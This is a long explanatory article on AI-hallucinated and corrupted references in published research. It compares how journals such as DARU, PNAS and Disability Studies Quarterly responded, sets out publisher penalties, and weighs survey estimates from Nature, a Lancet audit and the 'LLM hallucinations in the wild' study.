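| *DARU* | Readers, who posted dozens of comments on PubPeer | 5 of 17 references don't exist, and 3 others have wrong DOIs or links | Two authors used ChatGPT to check the references | Editor's note after six days, but no update a year later |
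| *Disability Studies Quarterly* | A reader credited with an article they never wrote | 6 false citations in an article with 117 footnotes | The author used AI to generate extra references | Retraction by 31 March 2026 |
| *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* | A hospital librarian who couldn't find two of the articles | 12 of 14 references don't exist | The author submitted the wrong draft | Publisher investigating in March 2026, with no later outcome known |

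The *Disability Studies Quarterly* case is the most useful comparison because about 5% of the article's footnotes were affected, close to the dental paper's one reference in 23. Yet that journal retracted the article, while the dental journal corrected its paper. One difference is that the *Disability Studies Quarterly* author had sought extra references, and confirmed using AI to generate a list that would "bolster" the existing citations. The journal's editors, Brune and colleagues, checked the article's history and found that all the false citations had appeared after the first round of peer review. The journal also already banned AI-generated content, with a narrow exception for illustrating AI itself.

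Besides issuing the retraction, the editors audited every footnote after one complaint, found the other five false citations and contacted the scholars concerned. Richardson, one of the six, told Retraction Watch that the editor had handled the matter in a thoughtful and caring way. She suspects that most hallucinated citations go undiscovered. The journal now requires a DOI link for every citation that has one, so that copy editors can check it. The *International Dental Journal* may have done a similar audit, but it hasn't publicly reported one.

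The *DARU* case had a much worse reference list and a much weaker response. The article's last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the journal's editor-in-chief. COPE normally leaves the final decision on retraction to the editor, but makes an exception when the editor has a conflict of interest. Springer Nature, which publishes *DARU* on behalf of Tehran University of Medical Sciences, called the case complex, partly because another organisation owns the journal. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reported that the article still hadn't changed.

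In their acknowledgements, the *DARU* authors declared that they had used an AI tool for "partial language editing" and had reviewed the content. Abdollahi later told Retraction Watch that two of the authors had also used ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes, but that this had caused problems instead. The declaration was of limited use because it omitted this second use of AI.

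In the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* case, Marie Atallah, the sole author, had trouble producing a correct reference list. She told Retraction Watch that AI had introduced false sources during drafting and that she had kept some to verify later. Reporters could verify only four of the 21 sources in her first replacement list. All 25 in her next list appeared to be real, and she said the article's claims remained unchanged.

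Journals should be wary of that kind of repair. A claim may well be true even if its original reference was false, but if an author finds a source after writing the claim, someone needs to read the source and confirm that it supports the sentence. The dental journal faced the same problem on a smaller scale, since even an accurate reference to the preprint doesn't support the sentence in the introduction. It should also have asked the authors to delete the sentence or find a better source for it.

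### When journals did retract

Other recently retracted papers had problems besides false references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had given Microsoft's chatbot Copilot the PubMed identifiers of their sources to turn into formatted references, and didn't check the results. Most of the dozen or so references in the published list couldn't be traced. The authors had also made a figure with AI, against the journal's rules.

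That explanation is at least as innocent as Duane's, since the *PNAS* authors apparently began with real sources. It didn't save the paper, because readers could no longer follow most of its references. An honest account of the cause helps a journal decide whether there was misconduct, but the journal must still judge how much of the paper readers can use.

In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose author had used AI to find and understand sources and hadn't verified them before submission. Duane's team did something similar. But the retraction notice also reported evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, which is much more serious than a bad reference.

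In November 2025, *China Population and Development Studies* defended a paper on falling fertility in Hong Kong, saying that its core conclusions remained valid despite "some mismatches and inaccuracies" in the citations, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The paper's corresponding author then asked for a retraction, according to 李 and 梅, and the journal withdrew the paper on 15 December. The journal had first made the same argument as Duane, that the error didn't affect the conclusions, but the argument holds up for the dental paper.

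Failing to explain false references can also lead to a retraction. In May 2026, three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references didn't exist or listed the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. Taylor & Francis retracted it after the editors couldn't explain how the errors got there, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reported in November. Duane's candour probably mattered because it gave the journal a plausible account of a single error.

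Most publishers of such papers have done much less than any of these journals. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Some of those publishers may not have known about the problem, whereas the researcher named in the reference had complained to the dental journal. Even so, a correction within three months is relatively quick.

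### Penalties at submission

Authors can face harsher consequences if somebody finds a hallucinated reference before publication. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions containing such references. Alison Johnston of the *Review of International Political Economy* also bars authors from resubmitting the work to her journal. The Association for Computational Linguistics is more lenient about resubmission, and says in an update to its statement on rejecting papers that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

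Other publishers consider how serious the problem is. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject a manuscript, or ask for a revision if the faulty references don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it usually rejects a submission if faulty references make up more than a small part of the list or seriously damage the manuscript's integrity. Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor issues. Elsevier didn't answer Retraction Watch's questions in the short time available.

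The preprint server arXiv, which hosts Cabanac's 2021 paper, has one of the toughest penalties. It bans researchers from posting for one year if a submission contains AI-hallucinated references, according to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, an article from the publishers' association ALPSP. The ban also covers other "incontrovertible" signs that the authors didn't check a language model's output, such as a chatbot's comments left in the text.

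Under these rules, the same mistake could have very different results. If an editor had discovered the origin of entry 11 at submission, a Springer Nature journal might have withdrawn the manuscript, while a Taylor & Francis journal might have asked Duane's team to fix one line. arXiv could have barred the team from posting for a year, but its moderators would first have had to decide whether citing a real preprint with a false journal name was incontrovertible evidence. It probably wouldn't have been without Duane's later admission, because a person could have made the same mistake.

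Editors have a practical reason to be stricter before publication. Rejecting a manuscript takes one decision, and the authors can fix the paper and submit it elsewhere. A retraction usually requires an investigation and stays on the authors' record, so an editor needs stronger grounds for it. The difference in standards becomes harder to defend when a publisher would withdraw a manuscript over hallucinated references but leaves a published article with five of them unchanged for a year.

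## How common are such references, and would the surveys have counted this one?

In 2025, about one publication in 60 cited a work that doesn't seem to exist, according to one of the two best-known estimates. The other estimate is about one in 458 biomedical papers. Neither survey would likely have counted entry 11, because Cabanac's preprint is real.

### *Nature*'s survey

The higher figure comes from Naddaf and Quill's feature. *Nature*'s news team worked with Grounded AI, Morley's company, whose tool Veracity compares references with scholarly databases and the web. Grounded AI used Crossref and Europe PMC, a repository of open-access biomedical research, to take a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample had equal numbers for each month from five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. It covered all their subjects and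 included book chapters and conference papers. Springer Nature publishes *Nature*, but the news team is editorially independent.

Veracity looks for an exact match to each reference or, failing that, the closest one it can find. Mismatched titles or DOIs, missing authors and wrong journals count as major issues. The tool marks a reference as especially problematic if it can't find a paper that should be easy to find, such as one in a journal that scholarly databases index.

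Grounded AI then gave each publication a risk score based on how many of its references had major issues and how likely AI was to have caused them. To estimate that likelihood, the company had used two AI models to write 20,000 synthetic papers and noted which citation errors the models made most often.

*Nature*'s reporters manually checked the 100 publications with the highest scores. For each suspicious reference, they tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the cited journal's archive, stopping if they found the work.

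- In 65 publications, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. Naddaf and Quill call these references invalid.
- In 22, the references were genuine. Journals format references in many ways, and the tool had failed to recognise some of them.
- In 13, the reporters couldn't tell. Some of these cited articles in regional journals that don't publish in English, and others had mismatched details that could be human errors.

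Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with references that the reporters couldn't validate, and there was no clear difference between publishers. All five said they would investigate.

### From 65 publications to 110,000

Naddaf and Quill scale the result up to the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025:

65 / 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

They give it as "more than 110,000" and call it a rough estimate. Because it rests on only 65 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86,000 to 141,000, even if the sample represents the whole literature perfectly.

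The estimate is probably too low, mainly because the reporters checked only 100 publications. The tool found some risk in a few hundred more. If there were 300 of these and one in ten had an invalid reference, the total would rise from 65 to 95 publications, and the estimate to about 166,000. The risk score is also higher for papers with many bad references, so a paper with only one could easily fall outside the top 100.

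Weber-Boer of Digital Science thinks the true number is almost certainly higher for another reason: large publishers can afford more checking than small ones. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, says Veracity flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published work, which suggests publishers catch many of them.

There is some evidence against this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* traced the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Both findings could be true if journals mostly remove bad references by rejecting whole manuscripts, because a rejected preprint has no published version to trace.

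The estimate could also be too high. Some of the "invalid" references may point to obscure works that exist, and people may have produced others without AI. Papers dated before ChatGPT's release cite Tay's example, a non-existent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, although those dates may be false. Morley says that the citation problems of 2025 differ from those his team saw before LLMs became common, which points to AI as the main cause. But the feature doesn't report the same check on papers from an earlier year, such as 2019, which would show how many invalid references to expect without chatbots. The sample also gave the five publishers equal weight, although they differ in size, and left out smaller publishers.

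### The *Lancet* audit

The lower figure comes from the audit by Topaz's team, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the team scanned 2,471,758 papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full-text biomedical articles. The papers had 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

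The team classed a reference as fabricated if it was missing from every database they searched, and as a reference error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch gives the yearly rates:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | As a percentage |
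|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.04% |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 0.22% |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 0.36% |

By this measure, the rate rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. News reports often describe a twelvefold increase because they count references rather than papers. The Decoder reports about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

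Fabricated references were 57% more common in review articles than in other papers. This is worrying because doctors often read a review instead of the individual studies. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem was concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, but declined to give figures for individual publishers.

The researchers tested their system on 500 records to estimate how often it was right when it called a reference fabricated. As Practical Neurology points out, they did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed, so the audit sets no upper limit on how common they are. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

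### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* takes a different approach. Its authors, most of them at Cornell University, did not try to decide whether each individual reference was hallucinated. They measured how many references they couldn't match to any known work before LLMs became common, and treated the later increase as the effect of AI:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before LLMs

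If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.3% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3%. Subtracting the 2021 rate removes the effect of typing errors and database gaps, as long as these stay about as common as before.

The researchers collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. Then they used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

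The table shows their estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Collection | Contents | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
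| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with *Nature*'s 110,000, which counts publications rather than references and covers the whole literature. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined a 10% sample of papers and apparently scaled up the result.

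The authors call their figure conservative, and one of their rules supports this. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title. This makes the method less likely to count a false reference the more widely it spreads, and Tay's non-existent work, with its 43 citations, could have passed as real.

The study also found that most affected papers, like the dental one, have only a few faulty references. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. The dental paper has one faulty entry out of 23, or 4.3%, so it would belong to the first group if entry 11 counted as unmatched.

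The rise also follows the use of AI. arXiv subfields with more signs of LLM-assisted writing tended to have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). But using an LLM doesn't usually lead to a non-existent reference. Topaz and colleagues, in their later test of 26 models, cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of LLM-assisted writing. Even by *Nature*'s higher estimate, under 2% of publications contain a non-existent reference, so most of these authors either check their references or use the model for other things.

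### Higher rates at computer-science conferences

Conference papers in computing have higher rates than the general literature. *HalluCitation Matters*, the study of computational-linguistics papers, covered nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three conferences. Naddaf and Quill report that 2.6% of the 2025 papers had at least one potentially hallucinated reference, up from about 0.3% in 2024. They also cite an analysis by Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo that estimated 2% to 6% for four other computing conferences in 2025. That analysis's count included references with rephrased titles as well as works the researchers couldn't find.

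Computing education research has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 were hallucinated. The proceedings of SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, had three in 2025 and 17 in 2026. A few papers can change such small totals a lot. At another conference in 2025, a single paper had seven hallucinated references.

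### Why *Nature*'s rate is seven times the *Lancet* rate

*Nature*'s survey put the share of 2025 publications with at least one reference to a non-existent work at about 1.6%, and the *Lancet* audit put it at 0.22%. Since both figures measure the same thing, the gap must come mostly from where the researchers looked and which references they could check.

Differences in subject can't explain most of the gap. *Nature*'s sample included computer science and social science, where *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found markedly higher rates, while the *Lancet* audit covered only biomedicine. But *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also found an increase of 1.43 points in PubMed Central, the same archive the *Lancet* audit used, and that is more than six times the audit's result.

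The PubMed identifier is the more likely reason. PubMed gives identifiers only to real articles, so a reference to an article that doesn't exist shouldn't have one. The *Lancet* audit could find a fabricated reference only if it had acquired the identifier of an unrelated paper. The audit excluded the 28.5 million references without identifiers, which probably included most of the fabricated ones, along with many genuine books, websites and conference papers.

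A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, so software at the publisher or at PubMed Central probably adds most of them, including the wrong ones, by matching each reference to the nearest real article. The same reader searched reference lists for entries with both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors, which are common placeholder names, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a 2025 materials-science article with at least nine apparently hallucinated references. Its false DOIs didn't resolve. The audit didn't cover the article because PubMed Central doesn't include that journal.

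The gap is even wider per reference. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 39 references that the team could check, so a rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of the checked references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025, about 20 times as much.

*Nature*'s figure is therefore the better estimate of how many publications are affected. The *Lancet* audit is more useful for tracking change over time because the team applied the same strict rules to every year.

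### Would the surveys have counted entry 11?

Only the *Lancet* audit covers the period when the dental paper came out. The paper appeared online three days too late for *Nature*'s sample of 2025 publications, which included Elsevier journals. But each survey's definition shows how it would have treated a reference like entry 11.

| Survey | What it counts | Likely verdict on entry 11 |
|---|---|---|
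| Naddaf and Quill | References to works that don't seem to exist | Flagged by the software, then cleared by hand |
| The *Lancet* audit | References with a PubMed identifier that are in no database | Excluded, or classed as a reference error |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Titles that match no known work, above the level before LLMs | Real |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | References that nobody can trace to a real publication | Probably real |
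| *Testing Our Foundations* | References with "verifiably fabricated bibliographic information" | Possibly hallucinated |

*Nature*'s survey probably wouldn't have counted this reference. That is the most surprising result, because the feature opens with the reference and later calls it invalid. Veracity would probably have flagged the wrong journal and faulty DOI as major issues. But with so few faulty entries, the dental paper might not have scored high enough for a manual check. If it had, the reporters would probably have found the preprint through a web search and accepted the reference without looking in *Nature*'s archive. A reporter might still have noticed the wrong journal and objected, but the survey counted references to works that didn't exist.

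The *Lancet* audit would have excluded entry 11 if it had no PubMed identifier. If software had given it the identifier of Else's news story, the audit might have flagged it because the title and authors didn't match. The researchers would then have searched for the title, and any database that includes arXiv preprints would have shown that the work exists.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* judges a reference by its title alone. The missing subtitle might have prevented a match in the first search, but Google Scholar would almost certainly have found the preprint, so the reference would not have been counted. *Testing Our Foundations* has the broadest definition, which covers fabricated bibliographic information such as a false journal name. But it classified references conservatively and usually required more than one clue. Without Duane's admission, it might have treated the entry as an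 ordinary mistake.

Corrupted references may therefore be common and still be missing from the totals. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* acknowledges that a model can combine a real title with false details, but cites evidence that such cases are relatively minor. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, in which GPT-4o produced fewer fabricated references than real ones with errors. Authors and copy editors may correct many of these errors before publication, so the proportions in print could differ.

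Researchers could estimate AI's share of corrupted references by comparing how often references named the wrong journal before and after 2022. An increase would suggest how many errors came from AI rather than ordinary human mistakes, even if nobody could tell which ones. None of these surveys reports such a comparison. Hosseini told Retraction Watch that the "bigger and more important problem" is AI-generated references that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly hallucinated.

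### Are hallucinated references disappearing?

The *Lancet* audit and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* both found a steep rise that began around the middle of 2024. The *Lancet* researchers suggest that the rise came so long after ChatGPT's release because papers typically take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. That may explain the delay in journals, but *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a similar delay on preprint servers, which post papers much faster. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the rise came when AI search tools and research assistants, which became available later than ChatGPT, encouraged people to let AI find their references.

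The growth may have slowed since then. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose only about 11%, from 51.3 at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. The *Lancet* rate rose more, from one paper in 458 to one in 277, but that compares early 2026 with the average for all of 2025. The audit ends after seven weeks of 2026 data, which are too few to establish a new trend.

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch published its regular roundup of links, *Weekend reads* (2026), under a headline saying that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) provides strong recent evidence for that view. The two Stanford researchers repeated tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked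 ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some models still did.

Queen and Zou class this finding as "expired", but by their definition models could still make many errors. A finding expires when a trend line fitted across the models puts the effect at a fifth or less of its original size. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding could expire while a typical new model still invented 11% of its references. The best models seem to do much better. Queen and Zou also found that hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not disappeared, and many research papers are about niche subjects.

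The prompts may also have been relatively easy, because a model writing a general review can choose famous papers. Topaz and colleagues asked for the one missing reference in a specific passage and, without web search, got many more fabrications from models released in 2026. Their task is closer to what a researcher asks for when looking for a source for a sentence they have already written.

Queen and Zou's reported improvement also concerns references to works that don't exist, so it may not extend to references like entry 11. In the other 2026 tests with web search, only about half of the references had every checked detail right. If newer models keep finding real papers but still get some details wrong, corrupted references could remain common even as fabricated ones become rare.

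No published survey yet shows whether better models have reduced the number of false references in journals. Some authors still use older or cheaper models, and a paper submitted at the end of September 2026 would typically appear between January and April 2027. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination already in print "does not go away when the AI gets better". Those false references will stay unless journals correct them.
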